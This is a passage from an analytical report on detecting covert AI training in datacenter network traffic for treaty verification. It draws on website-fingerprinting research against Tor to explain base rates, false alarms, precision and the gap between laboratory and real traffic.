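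Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, is the closest match because it is a form of training. If it adjusts all the parameters, it has to exchange gradients for all of them. A method called LoRA adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the exchange should be much smaller. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded both kinds of fine-tuning and labelled both as training. Their classifier recognised 94% to 100% of ordinary training traces, so it would probably flag lawful fine-tuning too.

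Recommendation models, which predict what a customer will watch or buy, also need training. Their gradients should produce similar bursts, alongside traffic from large lookup tables spread over many machines. When the models later respond to customers' requests, their traffic should look more like inference.

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training. A language model generates answers, a program scores them, and the system updates the model and sends the new parameters to the machines that generate the next answers. An hour of traffic could contain long stretches that resemble inference and shorter ones that resemble training.

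Scientific simulations can have a regular rhythm without involving AI. A weather model, for example, advances in small steps of simulated time. At each step, machines handling neighboring regions exchange the values along their shared borders, and they may also use AllReduce to compute totals. The amount of data depends largely on the size of those borders, so it may differ from the gradient traffic of a large AI model even when the timing is similar.

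Storage replication, which copies data to other machines as a safeguard, is less likely to be confused with training. It can move a lot of data, but the transfers follow new files or a backup schedule, and no calculation has to finish between bursts. The traffic looks more like checkpoint saving. A detector that relied mainly on volume might still flag replication.

For recommendation models, reinforcement learning and storage, these comparisons rest on how the work is organised, not on measured traffic. The evidence on scientific work is limited. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a Princeton cluster of 319 GPUs shared by 12 departments. A neuroscience job on four GPUs produced bursts about once a minute, within a larger pattern that repeated every 17 minutes. A psychology job produced bursts at intervals of 10 and 60 seconds. An electrical engineering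 job on 16 GPUs repeated a seven-second cycle for 12 hours with almost no variation.

Sheinberg and colleagues think the engineering job was probably AI training. They knew each job's department but not what it computed, so the neuroscience and psychology jobs may have been training too. Each of those two jobs also ran inside a single server, so a tap on the network between servers would have missed the bursts. The study shows that regular bursts are easy to find on a shared research cluster, but it doesn't show how many come from something other than training.

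Of Rahman and Tajdari's 185 runs without machine learning, 65 were known scientific programs, such as simulations of bodies moving under gravity. However, their false positive rate pools these runs with inference, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle time. They tested the classifier on runs it had not been trained on, but apparently not on unfamiliar kinds of lawful work. In simulated data, the power-meter detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1% on declared inference. A scientific simulation with regular steps could set off many more false alarms.

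### Legal and physical classes

A detector that never mistook other work for training might still fail to identify treaty violations. Training leaves traces in network traffic, but whether it is forbidden is a legal question that may depend on its scale, its purpose or whether the operator declared it.

Proposed rules often set thresholds based on total computation. Rahman and Tajdari cite a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. They also cite a treaty proposal that would monitor, restrict or ban training above certain thresholds while allowing inference. If a treaty banned runs above 10²⁶ operations and a run reached that total on day 60, its traffic could look the same on day 59, when the run was still lawful, as on day 61, when it was in violation.

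Published accuracy figures do not measure this distinction. Every training trace in Gargiulo and Kulp's data came from a single GPU. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, one such chip would need about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Under a treaty whose only restriction was that limit, every trace they counted as correctly detected training would have been a false alarm.

*MonkeyTree* (2026) notes that the bursts grow in proportion to the size of the model. But a large model trained briefly can use less computation than a smaller one trained for months, so the inspector would have to estimate the total computation over the whole run. An hour of traffic can show that training is under way, but not how much training came before that hour.

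A missing declaration is easier to deal with, because the inspector can compare an apparent training run with the operator's register. The inspector still has to identify from the traffic which declared job is running, or a forbidden run could pass as a permitted one of similar size. Purpose is the hardest to establish, because two runs with the same model design, hardware and settings can produce the same traffic even if one trains on medical records and the other on material a treaty forbids.

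The boundary between training and inference may also become less useful to treaty writers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that fine-tuning is becoming more powerful and that developers can improve a model's results by using more computation for inference. If a treaty regulated some of that work, the inspector would also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden inference.

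The closest parallel in website fingerprinting is the harder version of Panchenko and colleagues' test, in which the background set still included other pages from the target's own site. For an inspector, those pages correspond to lawful training, which a detector could correctly identify as training but wrongly report as a violation.

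## Base rates and false alarms

A detector that seldom mistakes lawful work for a violation will still raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare enough. The share of observed cases that are real targets is the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy. When the base rate is low, a website-fingerprinting attack can be more than 90% accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

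### Precision from Bayes' theorem

An experiment on labelled traces measures how often a target raises an alarm. Someone who receives an alarm needs to know how often alarms come from targets. Bayes' theorem converts the first rate into the second.

Call the base rate b, the true positive rate TPR and the false positive rate FPR. Targets that raise an alarm make up b × TPR of all cases, and non-targets that raise an alarm make up (1 − b) × FPR. Every alarm belongs to one of these groups, so the share of alarms that are correct is

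precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

When targets are rare, the base rate b is small, so the share of all cases that are false alarms, FPR × (1 − b), is close to the false-positive rate (FPR). The share that are correct alarms is at most b. If FPR is clearly larger than b, most alarms are therefore false, even if the detector catches every target.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this calculation to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

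Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log entries a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten entries. The base rate of intrusive entries is therefore 2 in 100,000. If a detector flagged every intrusive entry and raised a false alarm on one benign entry in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged only 70% of the intrusive entries, precision would fall to 58%. If it flagged all of them but raised a false alarm on one benign entry in 1,000, precision would be about 2%. For rare targets, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate, and Axelsson calls it the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

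Nobody had yet measured how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most people lose all trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson also cites old advice to burglars to attack an alarm system during a site's normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and less likely to respond.

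### Four pages among 30,000

Juarez and colleagues applied the same calculation to website fingerprinting. In their open-world test on four popular home pages, the classifier had an accuracy above 90%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate that settled at 2.6% as they added more pages. They then calculated the precision those rates would give for users with different habits.

| Assumed browsing | Base rate | Precision as printed | Precision by the formula |
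|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 30,000 pages equally likely | 0.013% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The four home pages, as often as in real browsing logs | 3.52% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Four less popular pages, as often as in the same logs | 0.5% | 0.13% | 13.4% |

In the first row, about 249 of every 250 alarms are false. Juarez and colleagues recognised that this was too pessimistic for popular sites such as Google, which people visit more often than the average page. The second row uses the logs of paid office workers described earlier, and nearly half of its alarms are still false.

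The printed figure in the third row appears to be a mistake. With the same classifier, precision must rise with the base rate, so it can't be lower at 0.5% than at 0.013%. Most likely, someone added a percent sign to a proportion of 0.13, so the figure should be 13%. The corrected precision is a hundred times higher, which weakens the result, but the argument still holds because roughly seven in eight alarms would be false. Juarez and colleagues also thought that a realistic target, such as one entry on a whistleblower's blog, would have a lower base rate than any of these pages.

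### Wang's r-precision

Many later studies reported precision without stating a base rate. They calculated it as the share of alarms in their test data that were correct. In *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2020), Wang objects that this implicitly assumes users visit monitored pages as often as the experimenter did. Test sets often contained similar numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, which implies that about half of a user's visits are to monitored pages.

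Wang made the assumption explicit. Suppose that for every monitored visit the user makes r unmonitored ones. The monitored visit produces, on average, TPR correct alarms. It may also produce what Wang calls a wrong positive, in which the classifier realises that the page is on the list but names the wrong one. Write WPR for the share of monitored visits that end this way. The r other visits produce r × FPR false positives between them, and so

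r-precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

The base rate is 1 / (1 + r), so r = 1,000 means that about one visit in a thousand is monitored. If there are no wrong positives, the formula is Bayes' theorem in another form.

Wrong positives need their own term because they come from monitored visits, so they become rarer as those visits do. In an invented example, a test contains 20,000 monitored and 80,000 unmonitored visits, with a TPR of 90%, 1,000 wrong positives and 80 false positives. At r = 1,000, the precision is 46%. Counting the wrong positives as false positives would raise the calculated FPR from 0.1% to 1.35% and lower the calculated precision to 6%.

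A detector that only reports whether covert training is under way has no wrong positives. A detector that also named the kind of violation would produce one whenever it labeled a real violation as the wrong kind. An inspector might well forgive that error, since the operator would have broken the treaty either way.

To find realistic values of r, Wang gave acquaintances a program that counted visits in their browser histories, and reported the results for four of them. The program counted visits to the 100 most popular sites and to 100 sites banned in various countries, mostly for file sharing or streaming. When each site was counted once per browsing session, r was between 14 and 33 for the popular sites. For the banned sites it was 274, 1,896, 2,534 and 54,338, though the last figure is based on a single visit. Four acquaintances using ordinary browsers are a small and imperfect sample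 of Tor users, but the results suggest that a ratio of 1,000 is more realistic for sensitive pages than a ratio of one.

### A strong attack at low base rates

Deep Fingerprinting was the best attack in the tests by Shadbeh and colleagues, with the precision of 0.956 and recall of 0.922 mentioned earlier. That precision is for r = 10, and at r = 1 it is 0.987. They plot the curves for larger ratios but don't print the values for this threshold, which readers can calculate from the published numbers.

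Dividing recall by r-precision gives the denominator of Wang's formula, which is 0.922 / 0.987 = 0.934 at r = 1 and 0.922 / 0.956 = 0.964 at r = 10. The difference of 0.030 is nine times the false positive rate (FPR), so the FPR is about 0.34%.

| Unmonitored visits per monitored visit (r) | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | Printed |
| 10 | 0.956 | Printed |
| 100 | about 0.73 | Calculated |
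| 1,000 | about 0.21 | Calculated |

The classifier and its threshold are the same in every row. If an eavesdropper used it to look for one visit in a thousand, about four in five alarms would be false. Wang had tested Deep Fingerprinting on different data and found a similar pattern, with a precision of 0.995 at r = 1 and 0.143 at r = 1,000.

Shadbeh and colleagues chose r = 10 as their main benchmark because the best attacks all score close to 1 at r = 1, while false positives dominate the results at extreme ratios. This choice is sensible for comparing classifiers, but less helpful for deciding whether an attack threatens someone who rarely visits a sensitive page, or whether a detector would work when there are very few violators.

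### What a stricter threshold buys and costs

Shadbeh and colleagues set the threshold behind those figures to give the best balance of recall and precision at r = 10. An attacker who expected targets to be rare would choose a stricter threshold.

Shadbeh and colleagues measured how lowering the false positive rate affected missed visits to each page. At a false positive rate of about 0.5%, the classifier missed or misnamed fewer than 10% of visits for more than 78% of the monitored pages. At 0.05%, it missed or misnamed fewer than 25% of visits for more than 71% of the pages. If this reduction lowered overall recall from about 94% to 75%, precision at r = 1,000 would still rise from roughly 16% to 60%. However, some of the other attacks could not reliably reach a false positive rate of 0.05%.

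Wang designed checks that raise precision by giving up some recall. The most successful one works with k-fingerprinting, an attack that uses 1,000 decision trees. It compares the classifier's chosen page with the three runners-up and rejects the answer if the runners-up also match the trace at all well. At r = 1,000, this raised precision from 0.024 to at least 0.86, while recall fell from about 0.9 to about 0.4. Wang gives precision as a lower bound because the check let through no false positives in 80,000 unmonitored visits, which isn't enough to prove that the rate is zero. Another method accepted an answer only when four different classifiers agreed on it, and reached a precision of at least 0.845.

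These checks work because classifiers tend to be less confident in false alarms than in correct ones. Discarding alarms at random would not improve precision. Wang (2018) points out in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* that ignoring every second alarm halves both the false positive rate and the number of correct alarms. So a developer who announces a lower false positive rate should also report how recall changed.

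Like Classify-Verify, the confidence check helps little when innocent cases closely resemble the targets. Wang tested it on 100 Wikipedia articles about sensitive topics, with other Wikipedia articles as the background. At r = 20, precision rose from 0.09 to only 0.28, and recall fell from 0.52 to 0.2. At r = 1,000, precision rose from 0.002 to 0.008. An inspector looking for forbidden training among lawful training jobs would have the same difficulty.

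### More examples of innocent traffic

Training a classifier on more background traffic can reduce false positives without lowering recall. Shadbeh and colleagues kept the monitored examples at 200 per page and varied the number of unmonitored traces in the training data. They adjusted the threshold each time to keep recall at 90%.

| Unmonitored training traces | False positive rate at 90% recall | Precision at r = 100 |
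|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 0.8% | about 0.53 |
| 20,000 | about 0.2% | about 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 traces or so. Even the better classifier would have a precision of only about 0.3 at r = 1,000.

Wang found a similar benefit when training and testing on larger open worlds. With r fixed at 20, precision rose from 0.28 to 0.93 as the number of unmonitored pages grew from 100 to 80,000. Wang concluded that earlier researchers saw precision fall in larger worlds only because they had also let r grow. The growth in r accounts for much of the fall in precision that Panchenko and colleagues reported, but not for the fall in recall.

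Inspectors could cut false alarms by recording more of a data center's lawful traffic, provided the recordings cover different kinds of work. A data center produces this traffic all day, while examples of covert training are scarce.

### Five hundred clusters and one violator

Suppose a treaty covers 500 clusters, each a group of machines working together, and one cluster is secretly training a forbidden model around the clock. For each hour of traffic from each cluster, a detector either raises an alarm or doesn't. It catches 95% of the violator's hours and raises a false alarm on 1% of lawful hours. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are about as good as the best in the experiments on training detection.

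| In one day | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator's hours | 22.8 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Lawful hours | 119.8 | 11,856.2 | 11,976 |
| Total | 142.6 | 11,857.4 | 12,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of hours correctly, so a developer could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. But only 16% of its alarms are correct, and the inspector receives about 120 false alarms every day.

In a test set split evenly between covert training and lawful work, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Rahman and Tajdari's data was close to that split, with training in 62% of the recordings. By calculation, about 98% of their classifier's alarms were correct. If the classifier had the same error rates on each hour of traffic from the 500 clusters, its precision would be 6%, and it would raise about 370 false alarms a day.

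Reducing false positives raises precision much more than improving the detection rate does. If the detector caught every one of the violator's hours, precision would rise only from 16% to 17%.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 66% |
| 0.02% | 2.4 | 90% |

To get nine correct alarms in ten, the detector would need to be wrong on only about one lawful hour in 5,000.

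The base rate in this example is also a guess, and the parties to a treaty would disagree about it. Someone who suspects that one cluster in 500 is cheating should give a single alarm a 16% chance of being correct. Someone who suspects one in 50,000 should give it about 0.2%, even if they both agree on how well the detector works. This is less of a problem in website fingerprinting because, as Wang notes, an attacker can run the same attack without knowing r. An inspector who has to persuade other governments needs to give an estimate of the base rate.

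### Combining windows

The strongest answer to the base-rate problem is that a sensible inspector would wait for repeated alarms rather than act on a single hour. A large training run lasts for weeks, so a violator will keep setting off the detector, while chance false alarms on a lawful cluster should soon stop.

An alarm is 95 times as likely from a violating hour as from a lawful one, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds that a given cluster is the violator by 95. Those odds start at 1 to 499. One alarm raises them to 95 to 499, which is the 16% probability above. If a second alarm's errors are independent of the first alarm's, it raises the odds to 9,025 to 499, a probability of about 95%.

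If the inspector flags a cluster only when it raises at least 12 alarms in 24 hours, the rule will practically always catch the violator, which averages almost 23. A lawful cluster averages one alarm every four days. If these false alarms are independent, the chance that it raises 12 in a day is about 2 in a billion billion, and the inspector would wait about two trillion years on average for a false flag. Even with a threshold of five alarms a day, the inspector would wrongly flag a cluster only about once every 18 months.

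Combining windows also lets an inspector use a stricter threshold, accepting a lower detection rate per hour in return for fewer false positives, provided the rule requires fewer than 12 alarms. An attack with a recall of 40% has a 60% chance of missing someone who visits a forbidden page once, but at the same recall a cluster that trains all day would still set off about ten alarms. Wang makes a similar argument about people who visit the same page repeatedly.

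Wang also tested a version of this idea, in which the attacker watches 1,000 page loads and decides whether the person habitually visits sensitive pages. The cut-off is halfway between the number of alarms expected from someone with that habit and the number expected from someone who never visits such pages. Using k-fingerprinting with the confidence check, the attacker identified 63% of people who made two sensitive visits in 1,000 and 99% of those who made ten, and accused nobody wrongly. Without the check, the attacker wrongly accused 25% of innocent people when looking for a habit of ten visits, and 43% when looking for a habit of one.

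The unchecked attack did badly because false alarms far outnumbered the few real visits. An inspector looking for a large training run should have an easier time, because the violation fills most of the hours instead of a few in every thousand. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related remedy for intrusion detection, "waiting-time policies", as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

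### Errors that come back every hour

Two trillion years is not a believable figure for any real system, because it assumes that a detector's errors in one hour are independent of its errors in the next. Such errors tend to repeat, as Perry argued about innocent web pages, and a lawful cluster often runs the same job for days.

Suppose that 1% of the clusters run lawful jobs that always trigger the detector, and that the other lawful clusters never trigger it. The false positive rate per hour is still 1%, but the rule of 12 alarms now flags five lawful clusters along with the violator, so precision is 17%. Requiring 24 alarms out of 24 or watching for a month would still flag the same five.

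Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how the errors are spread across clusters. Every row of the next table has an average false positive rate of about 1%. The calculations assume that each cluster has its own error rate and that its errors are otherwise independent from hour to hour.

| Where the false alarms come from | Lawful clusters flagged per day, at 12 alarms | Lawful clusters flagged per day, at 18 alarms |
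|---|---|---|
| All lawful clusters, 1% of the time | Almost none | Almost none |
| 50 clusters, 10% of the time | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10 clusters, 50% of the time | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 clusters, all the time | 5 | 5 |

Combining windows can reduce false alarms from lawful jobs that occasionally look suspicious, and a stricter rule can do the same for jobs that look suspicious half the time. Neither method can distinguish a violator from a lawful job, such as fine-tuning, that looks like forbidden training in every hour.

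Even in the worst case, combining leaves the inspector with six clusters to investigate instead of 143 alarms a day. If the five lawful jobs run for a year, the inspector may be able to clear each of them once. If different jobs replace them every week, the inspector would have about 260 lawful clusters to investigate in a year. To distinguish these from the violator, the inspector would need evidence that does not fail on the same jobs, such as the operator's declarations or a different kind of sensor. Another detector trained on the same traffic might repeat the mistake.

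An inspector cannot tell from a single false positive rate per hour which row of the table applies. To show this, the developer would have to report the rate separately for each lawful job, and test many jobs instead of many hours of a few. If one job in 100 always triggers the detector, a test on ten randomly chosen jobs has a 90% chance of including no such job, even with a thousand hours of recording per job.

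## Laboratory traffic and real traffic

The false-alarm calculations above treat a detector's error rates as fixed. But those rates come from tests on a particular set of traffic, and they can change a great deal on another network, with other software or with real users.

### What the laboratory took for granted

Juarez and colleagues found six assumptions in the attacks on Tor that other researchers had published by 2014:

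- The user visits only pages on the attacker's list (the closed world).
- The user opens one page at a time, in a single tab.
- The attacker can tell where each page load begins and ends.
- Nothing else uses the connection, or the attacker can filter it out.
- The attacker can train on the same browser version, operating system and kind of network connection as the victim's.
- All websites follow templates. Only the attack by Cai and colleagues relied on this.

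Each test of an assumption used two crawls of the same 100 popular home pages, made no more than five days apart, with one condition changed between them. A classifier was trained on the first crawl, and its accuracy on held-back traces from that crawl was compared with its accuracy on traces from the second.

| Condition changed | Training traffic | Test traffic | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after |
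|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabs | One page | Second page starts 0.5 seconds later | 77.1% | 9.8% |
| Tabs | One page | Second page starts 5 seconds later | 77.1% | 8.2% |
| Browser version | 3.5.2.1 | 2.4.7 | 79.6% | 6.5% |
| Browser version | 3.5 | 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Network | Leuven | New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Network | Singapore | New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |

The two-tab test was scored generously, because naming either page counted as a success. When only the foreground page counted, accuracy fell by about another half. The classifier still failed with a longer delay of five seconds between pages, even though about 30% of the first page's traffic arrived before the second page started.

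The browser results depended on how much had changed between versions. Version 3.5.2.1 was a minor update to 3.5, and a classifier trained on either one worked fairly well on the other. Version 2.4.7 differed from both in major ways.

Juarez and colleagues think the network results arose because data centers sit closer to the internet's main links, which would make their connections resemble each other. The New York and Singapore machines were in data centers owned by the same company, while the Leuven machine was on a university network. Distance does not explain the results, since Singapore is much farther from New York than Leuven is.

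These results come from one classifier of that period. The other classifiers Juarez and colleagues tried were mostly less accurate to begin with and lost accuracy in similar proportions. The experiments also changed one condition at a time, whereas a real user might have a second tab open, an old browser and a home connection all at once. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could find the start and end of a page load, though they cited research on ordinary web traffic that had found this very hard. Wang and Goldberg (2016) examined the differences between laboratory and realistic conditions in *On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting*, and later researchers have reduced the loss of accuracy caused by extra tabs and background traffic.

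Much of that progress came from training on the difficult condition. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, trained 11 attacks on sessions with two to five tabs from 100 sites. They scored each attack on average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Deep Fingerprinting scored 0.46. ARES, which Deng and others had designed for this problem, scored highest at 0.78. An attacker who trains on mixed traffic can therefore recover part of the performance lost to a second tab, even in a closed world.

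Bahramali, Bozorgi and Houmansadr (2023), in *Realistic Website Fingerprinting By Augmenting Network Traces*, found a partial remedy for the network problem. They trained on traces from fast, steady connections and tested on traces from slow ones. With five labelled examples per site, an existing attack was right 64.4% of the time. They first trained their own attack on traces altered to imitate the changes a different connection might cause, and it was right 80% of the time.

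### Training on what real users do

Breaking assumptions one by one shows that each can matter, but not how well an attack would work against actual Tor users. A researcher watching real traffic between users and the guard has no labels showing which pages the users loaded, and so cannot check the classifier's answers. Nearly all researchers had therefore used synthetic traffic, which a script produces by loading pages from a list.

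Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, instead collected genuine traffic at a Tor exit relay they ran. An exit relay looks up the address of the site a user wants, so its operator can see the site's domain but not the page. For each trace, the classifier first predicted the site and then trained on the trace and its true label. In one week of July 2020, they observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites.

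Accuracy was above 95% when the attacker monitored five popular sites, below 80% for 25 sites, and about 60% for the full set of 100. Cherubin and colleagues concluded that an attacker was unlikely to succeed with more than a few sites. The five-site figure may overstate the attacker's success, because accuracy apparently includes correct answers of "unmonitored", which are more common when the list is short.

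Accuracy varied widely between sites, which the averages did not show. Cherubin and colleagues built a second monitored set from sites of varied popularity, and average accuracy was again about 60%. But for 262 of the 307 sites that appeared in the traffic, the classifier missed more than three-quarters of visits. One destination raised the average because it had more than 15,000 traces, nearly all classified correctly. The researchers suspect that these traces came from the Tor Browser checking for updates. When the attacker only had to decide whether a visit was to any monitored site in this set, average precision barely reached 0.1.

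Another experiment compared a classifier trained on scripted visits with one trained on genuine visits. Both were tested on genuine traffic to see how well they detected visits to five monitored sites. Average precision was 0.03 for the classifier trained on scripted visits and 0.52 for the one trained on genuine visits. Adding the scripted visits to the genuine training data brought no improvement.

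That gap may not be due to laboratory data alone, because the comparison was uneven. The script had visited each address only ten times, while the classifier trained on genuine traffic could learn from at least 100 visits to each monitored site. The script also loaded particular pages, while real users could open any page on the site. And 0.52 was the best result from ten randomly chosen sets of five sites. Other sets scored as low as 0.02, even with genuine training data.

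### Real background, scripted targets

Shadbeh and colleagues object that no attacker would have to train this way, because someone who wants to recognize a particular page can load it repeatedly and label every trace exactly. In their view, the background traffic was the part of the laboratory data that needed replacing, because scripted visits to other sites do not reproduce the variety of Tor users' activity.

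The researchers ran a guard relay in Canada, which they had kept online for more than a year so that Tor users would rely on it. At the relay, they recorded the direction and time of each cell from real users, but did not record users' addresses or try to identify their destinations. This traffic became the unmonitored set. For the monitored set, scripts on computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom loaded 103 pages through the same relay, at least 200 times each. The pages came from sites ranked just below the 10,000 most popular, so real users were unlikely to visit them and have those visits wrongly included in the unmonitored set.

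Deep Fingerprinting achieved the precision of 0.956 and recall of 0.922 reported earlier in a test where monitored visits made up about 9% of the total. The monitored traces came from Australia for training and from Canada for testing. The background traffic for training and testing was collected a month apart.

Unlike an internet provider, a guard can separate one tab's traffic from another's. The Tor Browser sends each site's traffic over its own circuit (a path through three relays), and the guard can tell the circuits apart. Shadbeh and colleagues repeated the test without this information, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. However, they extracted the traces using their own computers' logs of when each monitored page load began and ended, so the test still relied on one of the six assumptions.

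Shadbeh and colleagues also filtered the data heavily, keeping only about 1% of the 1.3 million client circuits that the relay carried each day. They removed connections that created abusive numbers of circuits, and circuits that began in the wrong way. Above all, they removed circuits with fewer than 200 cells (about 100 kilobytes), many of which had probably carried no web page.

An attacker could discard short circuits too, and keeping them would have made the attack look better, because the smallest monitored page took about 300 cells and anything much shorter is easy to reject. But because of the filter, the result doesn't cover very small pages, and the ratio of ten unmonitored visits to one monitored visit counts only traffic that already resembles a page load. Shadbeh and colleagues also left out monitored pages that often failed to load or asked visitors to prove they were human.

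### Why the two studies disagree

The main results of the two studies are not directly comparable, because Cherubin and colleagues mostly reported accuracy, while Shadbeh and colleagues reported precision and recall. But the choice of metric cannot fully explain why the first study concludes that attacks fail beyond a few sites and the second that they work well on 103 pages. Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three causes for the difference.

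One factor is where the traffic is observed. Its timing and order change on the way through Tor, so a classifier trained at the exit loses accuracy when used at the entry. Cherubin and colleagues had measured this loss using scripted visits in a closed world.

| Monitored sites | Trained and tested at the exit | Trained at the exit, tested at the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 65.1% |
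| 750 | 52.2% | 34.1% |

The loss is real, but it can't explain the results for 5, 25 and 100 sites, because Cherubin and colleagues got those results by both training and testing at the exit. Shadbeh and colleagues also give this cause little weight. They cite *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (2024), in which Jansen, Wails and Johnson simulated how traces change between exit and entry so that the training data would match. Shadbeh and colleagues report that the median F1 score was still only 0.35.

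Another possible cause is that an exit relay observes domains, so all pages on a site get the same label even when their traffic is very different. The page a victim opens may make up a small part of the training data or be missing from it. Consistent with this, Panchenko and colleagues found that a classifier had more trouble telling websites apart when many different pages represented each one.

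The remaining suggested cause is the amount of training data. In the last experiment by Cherubin and colleagues, a class could have as few as ten traces, while the later study had at least 200 visits to each page. Shadbeh and colleagues found that about 48% of their pages needed fewer than 20 training traces to reach a recall of 75%. Having only ten traces would therefore have reduced performance, but with exact page labels, ten might have been nearly enough for many pages. This suggests the labels were the more important cause, although the two studies used different classifiers.

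Shadbeh and colleagues say they cannot determine which cause mattered most. To protect Tor users, Cherubin and colleagues replaced site names with codes, kept no traces and destroyed their classifiers, so nobody can rerun their experiment with other labels or more data.

None of the three covers the difference between scripted visits and visits by real people. A script made all the monitored visits in the 2026 study, in both training and testing. Cherubin and colleagues also used scripted targets in their last experiment, the one Shadbeh and colleagues compare with their own. But Cherubin and colleagues' results for 5, 25 and 100 sites came from visits by real people, who may open several tabs or leave before a page has loaded.

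Tests on GTT23, a collection of genuine Tor traces, give further evidence that the difference between laboratory and real traffic matters. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) introduced the collection in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* because of evidence that synthetic data misrepresents the real world. Deng and colleagues used it to test their 11 attacks on 100 monitored sites. The best attack had a precision of 50.3% with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, and 36.3% with five times as many unmonitored visits as monitored ones. Deep Fingerprinting was among the three best attacks, but its precision was lower than these figures. In the study with scripted targets, its precision was 98.7% with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits.

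The same classifier is right almost every time on laboratory traffic and at best about half the time on real traffic. Real visitors may not account for the whole difference. The classes in GTT23 are presumably domains, because only an exit relay can observe where genuine traffic is going. Deng and colleagues also had only about 100 training traces per site.

Shadbeh and colleagues defend scripted targets by arguing that a person and a script send the same initial request, after which the browser loads the page by itself. They add that the Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and makes users' settings look alike, which leaves less room for personal variation. Their scripts also ran inside the real Tor Browser, because websites sometimes treat the usual automation tools differently. They concede that scripts do not capture pages whose content keeps changing, which dominate the most popular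 sites, but argue that guides for protesters and sites for whistleblowers are often static.

The argument is reasonable for a user who opens one static page and waits for it to load, and for a privacy tool like Tor that may be reason enough to worry. But it doesn't show what recall an attacker could expect across all visits to a page. Combining scripted targets with real background traffic adds another risk, because a classifier might learn to tell scripts from people instead of one page from another. Shadbeh and colleagues trimmed the ends of their traces partly to prevent this, and they name testing on real, precisely labelled targets as the next step.

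Real browsing behavior might also help an attacker. In *Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore*, Mitseva and Panchenko (2024) point out that people often open several pages of a site in a row. Attacks that judge each page load separately ignore this information. Mitseva and Panchenko also call the real-world feasibility of these attacks "highly debated".

### Two leading attacks fail on another network

Despite its limits, the 2026 study is a clear test of what happens when the network changes. The round trip to the relay took 68 milliseconds from the nearby Canadian computer and 223 milliseconds from the distant Australian one. Shadbeh and colleagues ran five attacks on the data and on the older laboratory traces from the Deep Fingerprinting study.

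| Attack | F1 on the older laboratory data | F1 when trained in Australia and tested in Canada | F1 when trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting (2023) | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 |
| Holmes (2024) | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 |
| Deep Fingerprinting (2018) | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Tik-Tok (2019) | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 |
| k-fingerprinting (2016) | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 |

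The two newest attacks performed best in the laboratory but failed on the unfamiliar network. Both recovered fully once the training data included Canadian traces. The safest comparison is between the last two columns, which differ only in the mix of networks, because the first column comes from different pages and computers.

Robust Fingerprinting failed because it depends on packet timing. It divides a page load into slots, 44 milliseconds by default, and counts the packets travelling each way in every slot. The extra 155 milliseconds of delay in Australia moves many packets into later slots, so the same page produces different counts. When Shadbeh and colleagues lengthened the slots to 300 milliseconds, recall rose from about 1% to 19% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Deep Fingerprinting, which uses only packet directions, had a recall of about 94%.

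They then added a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds between successive cells in the monitored test traces. Recall fell by about 3 percentage points for Deep Fingerprinting and from 98% to 31% for Robust Fingerprinting. Holmes's recall fell only from 96% to 79%, so random delay does not fully explain its collapse on the Canadian traffic.

A classifier that ignores timing can still lose accuracy. The one that Juarez and colleagues moved from Leuven to New York also compared sequences of cells, and it lost most of its accuracy. No one could have predicted the ranking in the middle column from the laboratory scores, which differ by less than 0.02 among the best three attacks.

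### One path out of two

Tor has since added a feature called Conflux, which splits a user's traffic between two circuits, normally with different guards, to avoid congestion. Each guard sees only the traffic on its own circuit, but the user's internet provider still sees both.

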